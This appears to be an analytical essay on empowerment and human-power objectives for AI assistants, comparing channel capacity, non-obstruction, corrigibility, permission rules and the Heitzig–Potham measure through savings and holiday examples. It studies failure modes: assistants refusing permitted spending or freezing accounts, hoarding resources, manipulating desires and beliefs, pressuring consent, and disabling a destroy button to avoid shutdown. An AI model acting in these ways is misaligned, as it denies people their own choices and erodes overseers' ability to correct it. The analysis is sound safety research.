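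Dekel and colleagues also drop the assumption that more options are never worse, so in their theory a person can prefer a smaller menu. Someone on a diet may value a salad at 8 and a slice of cake at 5, but know that they will order the cake if they see it. A café that serves only salad is then worth 8 to them, and a café that serves both is worth 5. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would send them to the café that serves both.

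### Many outcomes, none of them useful

The commenter who imagined an AI forcing a person to sit in front of an encrypting box made a related point. A small version of the box shows how empowerment differs from Kreps's measure. The box has ten switches with 1,024 possible settings, each leading to a different world, so the person has 10 bits of empowerment. One of those worlds is worth 10 to them and the rest nothing. If the settings are accurately labelled, they choose the good world and get 10. If the box scrambles the settings, they can only guess, and they get about 0.01 on average. Channel capacity is 10 bits in both cases, because it depends on whether different actions lead to different outcomes, not on whether the person can tell which action leads where.

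Counting only what a person tends to do doesn't solve this, because someone who flips the switches at random has just as much effective empowerment. Cannell's suggestion to model a real person's limits might help, if the assistant counted only the worlds that the person could choose deliberately. The assistant would then have a reason to label the switches.

The commenter saw a second problem that labels would not solve. People may want to limit their own power because they want others to have some of it, fear that it would corrupt them, or don't want to be able to cause a catastrophe with a typing error. They may also have arranged things as they like and not want to change them. In each case, an assistant that serves the person well leaves them with less channel capacity than the box would.

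### Leaving every goal at least as achievable

The remedies so far all give the assistant something to maximise. Alex Turner, who worked on the POWER theorems, proposed a condition that limits what an AI may do instead. He calls an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves the person able to achieve each of those goals at least as well as they could with it off:

*V*(goal, assistant on) ≥ *V*(goal, assistant off), for every goal in the set

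*V* is how well the person would do if they had that goal and acted with their actual abilities and weaknesses. The condition applies to every goal separately, so a gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another.

The example below compares two assistants helping a person who might want any of three things. Higher numbers mean that the person does better. One assistant freezes the person's bank account, which helps them save by preventing impulsive purchases. The other leaves the account alone and looks for better interest rates.

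| What the person might want | No assistant | Freezes the account | Finds better rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holiday this year | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A deposit for a house | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| A gift for a grandchild in ten years | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

On average the two assistants are equally good. Only the second is non-obstructive, because the first makes the holiday impossible.

The condition also rules out much of the manipulation that channel capacity permits. Turner's example is someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever they had wanted at the start. An assistant that talked every would-be traveller into staying at home would fail too, as would one that removed the desire to travel, because the condition uses the goals the person might have had before the assistant changed them.

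But non-obstruction only rules actions out, so an assistant that never does anything satisfies it. A designer could have the assistant maximise empowerment within that limit. It then could not stop the holiday, but it would have no reason to help make the holiday a good one.

The comparison with no assistant also allows hoarding. Take the assistant that could turn the person's savings into $673,000, compared with $219,000 if they invested the money themselves. If it lets them use their money as freely as they could have without the assistant, but refuses to release the other $454,000, they are no worse off for any goal, so it satisfies the condition while keeping two-thirds of the money. A designer who wanted the person to control those gains would need another rule.

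The set of goals matters too. Nearly any action makes some goal harder to achieve. For example, switching on any AI defeats the goal that no AI ever be switched on. Turner therefore allows small losses and leaves out silly goals, so somebody has to decide which losses are small and which goals are silly. He offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI systems and does not claim that anyone could calculate what a person would do for each possible goal.

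A more practical way to protect many goals at once is to let the person correct the assistant or switch it off. This is part of corrigibility, which requires an AI to follow a person's corrections without improperly influencing them. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a version of corrigibility for shutdown instructions. They prove that an AI meeting this definition shuts down when it should, leaves people their autonomy and avoids harming the user.

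An off switch helps with the accumulation problem if switching the assistant off also stops the harm. If it unfreezes the person's account, they can still go on holiday. The switch is much less useful once the assistant has put their savings into a bond that nobody can sell for twenty years, so the person has to find out about the plan before the assistant carries it out.

Cannell thinks corrigibility is useful only for an AI that starts with the wrong objective, and unnecessary if empowerment alone is enough. He allows that it might be useful for designs that mix empowerment with learned values. He prefers such a mixture himself, and a wrong λ can deprive the person of most of the benefit of their wealth, so there is a strong reason to include corrigibility in his design.

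### Offering help and waiting for an answer

JenniferRM proposed a simpler limit in a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. She suspected that any highly capable AI would be "morally bad" unless it followed the rule "never without my permission". She thought a pure empowerment objective would improve at once if the AI behaved like Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office that offered help based on what users were doing. The AI would tell the person that they seemed to be trying to empower themselves and ask whether they wanted to try something that might help.

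If consent is required, the assistant can't use the worst methods of keeping a person from spending, which are freezing an account, locking up savings and altering their desires, unless they agree. The empowerment formula treats a person who is trying to give up gambling the same as one who wants a holiday. A consent requirement lets the first accept a freeze and the second refuse one, so the assistant doesn't have to judge which of them has the better reason.

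An offer also lets the assistant share what it knows while leaving the decision with the person. The assistant may know more about interest rates, but the person knows more about what a week by the sea would mean to them.

The weakness is that the assistant still chooses what to offer, how to describe it and how often to ask. If it is maximising the person's empowerment, it has a reason to offer ten savings plans and no holidays. Suppose it asks every day whether the person wants to lock their savings away permanently, and each day there is a 5 per cent chance that they are tired or worried enough to agree. After 90 days, there is a 99 per cent chance that they have agreed at least once.

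A designer could reduce this risk by making a refusal stand for a year and letting people cancel an agreement within a month. The assistant would also have to describe its offers accurately, including what the person would give up. These rules are familiar from consumer protection, and they would probably protect a person's savings more than a better estimate of γ would. However, the assistant would still have a reason to look for wording that gets people to agree.

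JenniferRM's permission rule also covers only what the assistant does, so the assistant can still keep someone from spending by doing nothing. If it controls their money and they ask it to pay for the cruise, it could refuse without breaking the rule. So the person needs a second rule, that the assistant must carry out their instructions about their own money. With both rules, the empowerment objective affects only the assistant's suggestions.

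Asking permission every time would be tiresome if a household robot had to do it for each box it moved, and impossible if the person had collapsed and needed an ambulance. People could give general permission in advance for emergencies and small chores, and still require the assistant to ask before decisions that use up a lot of money or are hard to reverse. They would have to choose which actions need permission, but could change this later if the assistant asked too often or too rarely.

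One person's permission doesn't take away other people's grounds for objecting. A manager may be delighted that their assistant reserves every meeting room, but the rest of the team then has nowhere to meet.

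## Does counting attainable goals remove the incentive to accumulate?

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's assistant instead tries to increase the number of goals that people could attain. It still doesn't know which goals they have, but an option adds much to the score only if someone who wanted it would probably get it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a first version and a test of it in a gridworld. The formulas below are the revised ones from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026).

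Counting attainable goals penalizes the assistant for refusing everything a person asks for. But people with more money can usually attain more goals, so the assistant still has a reason to save money.

### One person's power

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. "Be in Lisbon", for example, covers every state in which they are in Lisbon. For each possible goal, the assistant calculates the person's capability *C*. If they have already attained the goal, *C* = 1. If they haven't but still could,

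*C* = γ_h × (average *C* in the next state)

*C* is therefore the chance of attaining the goal, multiplied by γ_h for every step of delay. With a γ_h of 0.99 per day, someone who is certain to reach Lisbon in three days has a *C* of 0.97. If the assistant has only a 50% chance of buying the ticket, *C* falls to 0.49.

The calculation uses the assistant's actual policy, meaning what it would do in each state. It also uses a model of how people pursue a goal, including their mistakes, which channel capacity leaves out.

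The person's individual power, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ (sum over all goals of *C*^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2, so reliable options count for more. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each between two different goals, can attain any of four goals with probability one half. With ζ = 2, each goal adds (1/2)² = 1/4, so the total is 1 and the power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

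Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven requirements. For example, the measure must treat all goals alike, ignore goals that nobody can reach, favour reliable options, and add up across unrelated situations. Their requirements for *C* allow several formulas, and they say they chose the simplest.

The measure handles the encrypting box well, giving the person about 10 bits of power if the switches have accurate labels and almost none if the box scrambles the settings. Their channel capacity is the same in both cases. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that high individual power guarantees a certain amount of channel capacity, but that people can have high channel capacity without being able to attain their goals.

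An assistant that counts goals also has a reason not to overwhelm people with choices. Suppose a person is about seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With ζ = 2, the assistant would offer about six options, while one that maximises channel capacity would offer as many as it could.

### From power to an objective

The assistant has to combine the power of different people at different times. The formulas for present power *P* and long-term power *L* are

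*P* = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ*I*))

*L* = −log₂ (average of (*P*-loss now + γ_r × *P*-loss next period + …)^ρ), where *P*-loss = 2^(−η*P*)

These are easier to think of as losses. If ξ, η and ρ (xi, eta and rho) all equal 1, a person with 0 bits contributes a loss of 1, a person with 1 bit a loss of ½, and a person with 2 bits a loss of ¼. The assistant adds up everyone's losses in each period, adds the periods together using the discount factor γ_r, and averages over possible outcomes. It aims to minimise this total. A larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful people, a larger η to the worst periods, and a larger ρ to the worst outcomes.

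Because a loss can never fall below zero, one person's gain in power can't always make up for another's drop in power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, which gives each a loss of 0.5 and a total of 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, their loss alone is 1, so no gain to the other can bring the total below 1. Heitzig and Potham intend this to protect a person's last remaining choice.

The assistant maximises *L* only softly, so it usually but not always takes the action with the smaller expected loss. A parameter β_r sets how strongly it prefers that action. If β_r = 5 and one of two actions has a 25 per cent larger expected loss, the assistant still takes the worse one about a quarter of the time. The maximisation is soft because any measure of power will probably miss something important, and an assistant that maximised it fully might sacrifice whatever the measure missed.

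### Two discount factors

The objective contains two discount factors, which need not be equal. γ_h reduces the value of goals that take a long time to reach, and γ_r reduces the weight of the power that people will have later.

For example, suppose a person could complete a degree in four years. With ζ = 2, this goal adds 0.43 to the sum inside their present power if γ_h is 0.9 a year, and 0.85 if γ_h is 0.98. Changing γ_r would not affect either figure, because it determines how much weight the assistant gives to whether the person will still be able to attain such goals in ten years' time.

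A designer who followed Cannell's advice to copy a human discount rate would therefore have to decide whether to use it for γ_h or γ_r. The incentive to save depends mainly on γ_r, although γ_h may seem the natural choice because it concerns how long people wait for what they want. In an alternative formula that first combines each person's power over their lifetime, Heitzig and Potham suggest basing the second factor on the person's life expectancy.

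### Refusing and obeying

Suppose the assistant controls a person's money and would pay for any one of four things. If each is a separate goal that the person could attain with certainty, their power is 2 bits. If the assistant always refuses to pay for one of them, their power falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If it refuses to pay for anything, the money adds nothing to their power, so the assistant gets no credit for savings it never lets the person use.

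Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will sometimes ask a person to confirm an order, but will eventually obey. They analyse a person who wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The assistant commits itself to acting after *k* matching answers in a row, where *k* counts the original order plus *k* − 1 confirmations. If the answers don't match, the process starts again. The person's capability for either goal is

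*C* = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

The numerator is the chance of giving *k* correct answers in a row, discounted for the time they take. The denominator accounts for rounds that end in a mismatch and have to start again. The table uses γ_h = 0.99 and an error rate of 10 per cent.

| *k* | What the person does | Capability *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the order | 0.891 |
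| 2 | Gives the order and confirms it once | 0.964 |
| 3 | Gives the order and confirms it twice | 0.958 |
| 4 | Gives the order and confirms it three times | 0.941 |

The best value is *k* = 2, so the assistant asks once before acting. A second confirmation would catch a few more mistakes, but the delay would outweigh that benefit. The 2025 formula gave *k* = 3 for the same numbers because it left out the delay of the final, successful round. With a γ_h of 0.9, the assistant would act on the first order.

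The calculation assumes γ_r = 0, so the assistant gives no weight to the person's power after the current step. Heitzig and Potham expect a higher γ_r to make the assistant ask more often, because delaying an irreversible action keeps the person's choice open.

That delay can be long. Suppose the person never makes mistakes, A and B are the only goals, and carrying out either leaves the person with 0 bits for good. The assistant can commit in advance to a waiting time. With γ_h = γ_r = 0.99, ζ = 2 and the other three parameters set to 1, it does best to wait 30 steps before obeying. A less patient assistant, with γ_r = 0, would wait only one. The wait is limited because longer delays lower the person's chance of getting what they want in time.

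Another difficulty is that the reward for obedience comes before the person asks for anything. If the assistant's policy is to pay for a holiday on request, the person has more power before they ask, because they could go. Once they ask, the assistant compares the outcomes of paying and refusing, and paying leaves the person poorer. An assistant that can reconsider at that moment therefore has a reason to refuse.

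A binding promise would prevent this. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one perfectly rational person, a fully maximising assistant does at least as well by committing itself in advance. The person can then plan around what it will do. In practice, someone would have to build an assistant whose promises were binding.

Even a good commitment might leave out the one purchase the person wants. The measure weights all goals equally, so refusing one of 1,024 equally attainable goals lowers it by only about 0.0014 bits, the same as under channel capacity.

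### What happens to enjoyment and desire?

Unlike POWER, this measure gives a goal its full value of 1 while the person is attaining it, so someone on the beach they wanted to visit gets credit for being there.

But every state must belong to at least one possible goal, so sitting at home also attains a goal, even if it isn't one the person has. If the holiday and the evening at home each attain one goal, the assistant scores them equally on that count and still prefers the evening at home because it leaves more money.

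The measure protects better against the assistant changing a person's desires. In the 2025 version, the assistant assumes that people's goals may change at any time, and it predicts their behaviour by drawing possible goals at random. It would therefore have no incentive to make someone stop wanting holidays, because doing so wouldn't change its prediction of their spending. This protection could fail if the assistant's model of human behaviour also included lasting habits, because breaking an expensive habit would lower the predicted spending.

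False warnings may also become less attractive. An exaggerated story about crime that keeps people away from a resort they want to visit lowers their capability for that goal.

### The savings model again

Suppose there is one person whose power is log₂ *W*, where *W* is their wealth, and that ξ, η and ρ all equal 1. Their loss in each period is then 1/*W*, and the assistant tries to minimise

1/*W*₀ + γ_r/*W*₁ + γ_r²/*W*₂ + …

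As before, spending on something that leaves nothing behind makes every later term worse and improves none, so for every γ_r above 0, the assistant's best plan is for the person to spend nothing.

Extra money does matter less to the rich under this rule. Spending $5,000 raises the yearly loss 190 times as much for someone with $10,000 as for someone with $100,000. Under the earlier rule, which added up bits, the ratio was about 14. This affects how the assistant weighs one person against another, but a rich person who is the assistant's only concern gets no more freedom to spend, because all of their losses are smaller in the same proportion.

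Freezing the account can still pay. Suppose that a freeze lowers this year's power by 1 bit, which doubles this year's loss from 1/*W* to 2/*W*. If it prevents the person from spending 20 per cent of their wealth, it also keeps each later loss at 1/*W* instead of 1.25/*W*. The freeze is worthwhile when

0.25 × γ_r/(1 − γ_r) > 1

This holds for any γ_r above 0.8, compared with 0.76 when the assistant added up bits. More generally, the assistant would freeze the account to prevent any single purchase larger than a fraction 1 − γ_r of the person's wealth. At a γ_r of 0.95 the limit is 5 per cent, up from 3.6 per cent, so the assistant is slightly more permissive.

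It gives much less credit for options that soon expire. The camper van from the earlier example costs 20 per cent of the person's wealth and adds options for one year. It can't reduce that year's loss below zero, however many options it adds.

| γ_r | Bits the van must add if the assistant adds up bits | Bits the van must add if the assistant adds up losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
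| 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | No number is enough |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | No number is enough |

If γ_r is 0.8 or more, the assistant would refuse the van even if the van let the person go anywhere in the world. The rule that protects people from losing their last options also prevents one very good year from making up for slightly worse ones.

Soft maximisation makes the assistant less consistent without making it take the person's enjoyment into account. If the assistant can reconsider when the person asks for a holiday that costs 20 per cent of their wealth, later losses total 25 per cent more if it pays than if it refuses. With β_r = 5, it refuses about three times in four. It refuses a purchase that costs 1 per cent of their wealth about 51 per cent of the time. It pays for some holidays by chance, and would pay just as often if the person hated travelling.

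All this assumes that money brings power, and one experiment suggests that resources can. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to increase their own empowerment by reaching states from which they could carry out many skills. The agents gathered resources and, in the survival game Crafter, built a house. Nobody has shown that an assistant would do the same for a person, but counting skills is closely related to counting attainable goals.

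### When the money goes to someone else

In the savings model, money is gone once the person spends it. An assistant that counts everyone's power also has to consider whoever receives the money.

Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant dividing a fixed amount of money between two people will split it equally if power rises in proportion to money or more slowly. With the logarithmic rule and $100,000, an equal split gives a total loss of 0.00004, compared with 0.0000625 for a split of $80,000 and $20,000. If power rises fast enough with money, the assistant can favour an unequal split. In one of their examples, where power is the square of a person's share, it gives everything to one person.

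This rule would help the colleagues who can't find a meeting room, because the assistant gives most weight to whoever has the fewest options. It can also change how the assistant treats a holiday. Suppose a traveller with $100,000 pays $20,000 to a hotel owner who has $50,000, and half of that covers food, fuel and other things the holiday uses up. The traveller ends up with $80,000 and the owner with $60,000. Their combined loss falls by about 3 per cent, so the assistant favours the trip.

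If the owner starts with $200,000 instead, the combined loss rises and the assistant opposes the same trip. Whether the traveller enjoys the hotel doesn't matter in either case. The assistant would prefer that the traveller stay at home and give the poorer owner the $20,000, since the gift would use up no food or fuel.

### The gridworld test

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version with a robot and a simulated human in a small grid. The human's goal was behind a locked door that the human couldn't open. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. The researchers set both discount factors to 0.99, ζ to 2, ξ to 1, η to 1.1 and β_r to 5.

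The robot first learned a model of how the human would act for each possible goal, then learned which of its own actions increased the human's power. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. If it had stayed in the doorway, the human would still have been stuck.

The human gave up nothing lasting when the door opened, so the test provides little evidence about accumulation. Heitzig and Potham also report no comparison with an assistant that maximises channel capacity, which would have had a reason to open the door too. They call for tests with real people in larger environments.

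### What the assistant may gain for itself

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant could gain more power than the people it helps. In one example, it opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The assistant hands over only the switches with readable labels before moving on to the next box, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay the next useful ones. It ends up keeping more switches than it gives away, and uses them only if that would help it open another box.

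They do not think this is necessarily bad if people's power also grows. But people might later want to stop the assistant, and it has reasons to make that difficult. In their analysis of a pause button and a destroy button, the assistant usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In a simulation where the person's power is 100 with the assistant's help and 90 without it, the assistant leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it in less than about one in eleven steps.

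The assistant is more likely to disable both buttons if people would lose a lot of power without it. A person would lose more if the assistant managed all of their savings and nobody else could, so saving on a person's behalf could strengthen the assistant's reason to resist being paused.

The measure might also encourage false beliefs. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or act selfishly. If both cooperate, each has a 75 per cent chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is 33 per cent and the other's is 100 per cent. If both are selfish, each has a 17 per cent chance. A person who expects the other to be selfish does better by cooperating, so the assistant can get both to cooperate by leading each to expect selfishness from the other. Both beliefs are false, but the measure rewards the result because it protects the less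 powerful of the two. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising false beliefs about what other people will do.

### Power as a limit

The assistant could treat human power as a limit instead of something to maximise, helping people with what they want as long as it did not reduce that power too far. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives one such rule, which permits an action only if the expected discounted loss from the next step onwards is no greater than it would be if power stayed at its present level for ever.

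This would remove much of the conflict over enjoyment. Within the limit, the assistant could learn that a person wants a cruise and help them choose a good one, and it would have no reason to argue for a cheaper one.

The limit may still be too strict. Suppose a person has $100,000 that earns 2 per cent a year, and the assistant correctly predicts that they will spend the same share every year. The logarithmic rule permits this spending only if their wealth does not shrink. They can spend about $1,960 at the start of each year, living off the interest. If their savings earn nothing and they have no other income, they can't spend anything. But someone with ten years to live who values future spending as much as present spending would want to spend roughly a tenth of their wealth this year.

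The rule can also become too loose if the assistant predicts badly. With a γ_r of 0.95, an assistant that treated every purchase as the last would let the same person spend nearly 29 per cent of their wealth this year. Next year it would compare the future with their new, lower power and let them spend nearly 29 per cent again. A limit based on the original level would prevent this, but Heitzig and Potham warn that such fixed limits can leave the assistant with no permissible action.

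### Weighting goals by likelihood

They also suggest giving more weight to goals that people probably have. The assistant would start without knowing a person's goals, form beliefs about them from what it observes, and replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by those beliefs. Depending on how quickly it learned and forgot, its behaviour would fall between empowering people in general and helping them with particular aims.

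This greatly increases the loss of power from refusing the one thing a person wants. Suppose again that the account can serve 1,024 equally attainable goals, but that the holiday now has half of the total weight. Refusing it lowers the person's power by 1 bit instead of 0.0014. If the holiday costs 20 per cent of their wealth, refusing it this year is worthwhile only if γ_r is above 0.8. If the holiday has 90 per cent of the weight, refusing it lowers their power by 3.3 bits and is worthwhile only if γ_r is above about 0.97.

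A designer could therefore reduce the conflict considerably by letting the assistant learn, but the result would then depend on what it learns. The weights must also account for how finely the list divides up goals. If "a holiday" is one of five equally weighted goals, refusing to pay for holidays lowers the score by 0.3 bits. If twenty destinations replace "a holiday" on the list, and all the goals are still weighted equally, the same refusal lowers the score by 2.6 bits, although the person's situation hasn't changed.

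Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write the list. But the prisoner with the six-digit lock would then have a million attainable goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that an assistant with this kind of objective can manipulate the choice of goals, and they do not claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself.

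Learned weights could also bring back the incentive to change what people want. Suppose a person is equally likely to want a trip abroad, which they have a 50 per cent chance of managing, or a walk in the park, which they can certainly take. With ζ = 2, the weighted average is 0.625. If the assistant persuades them to prefer the walk, raising its weight to 90 per cent, the average rises to 0.925. An assistant that scored the future by the goals it expected people to have by then would gain about 0.6 bits from this change.
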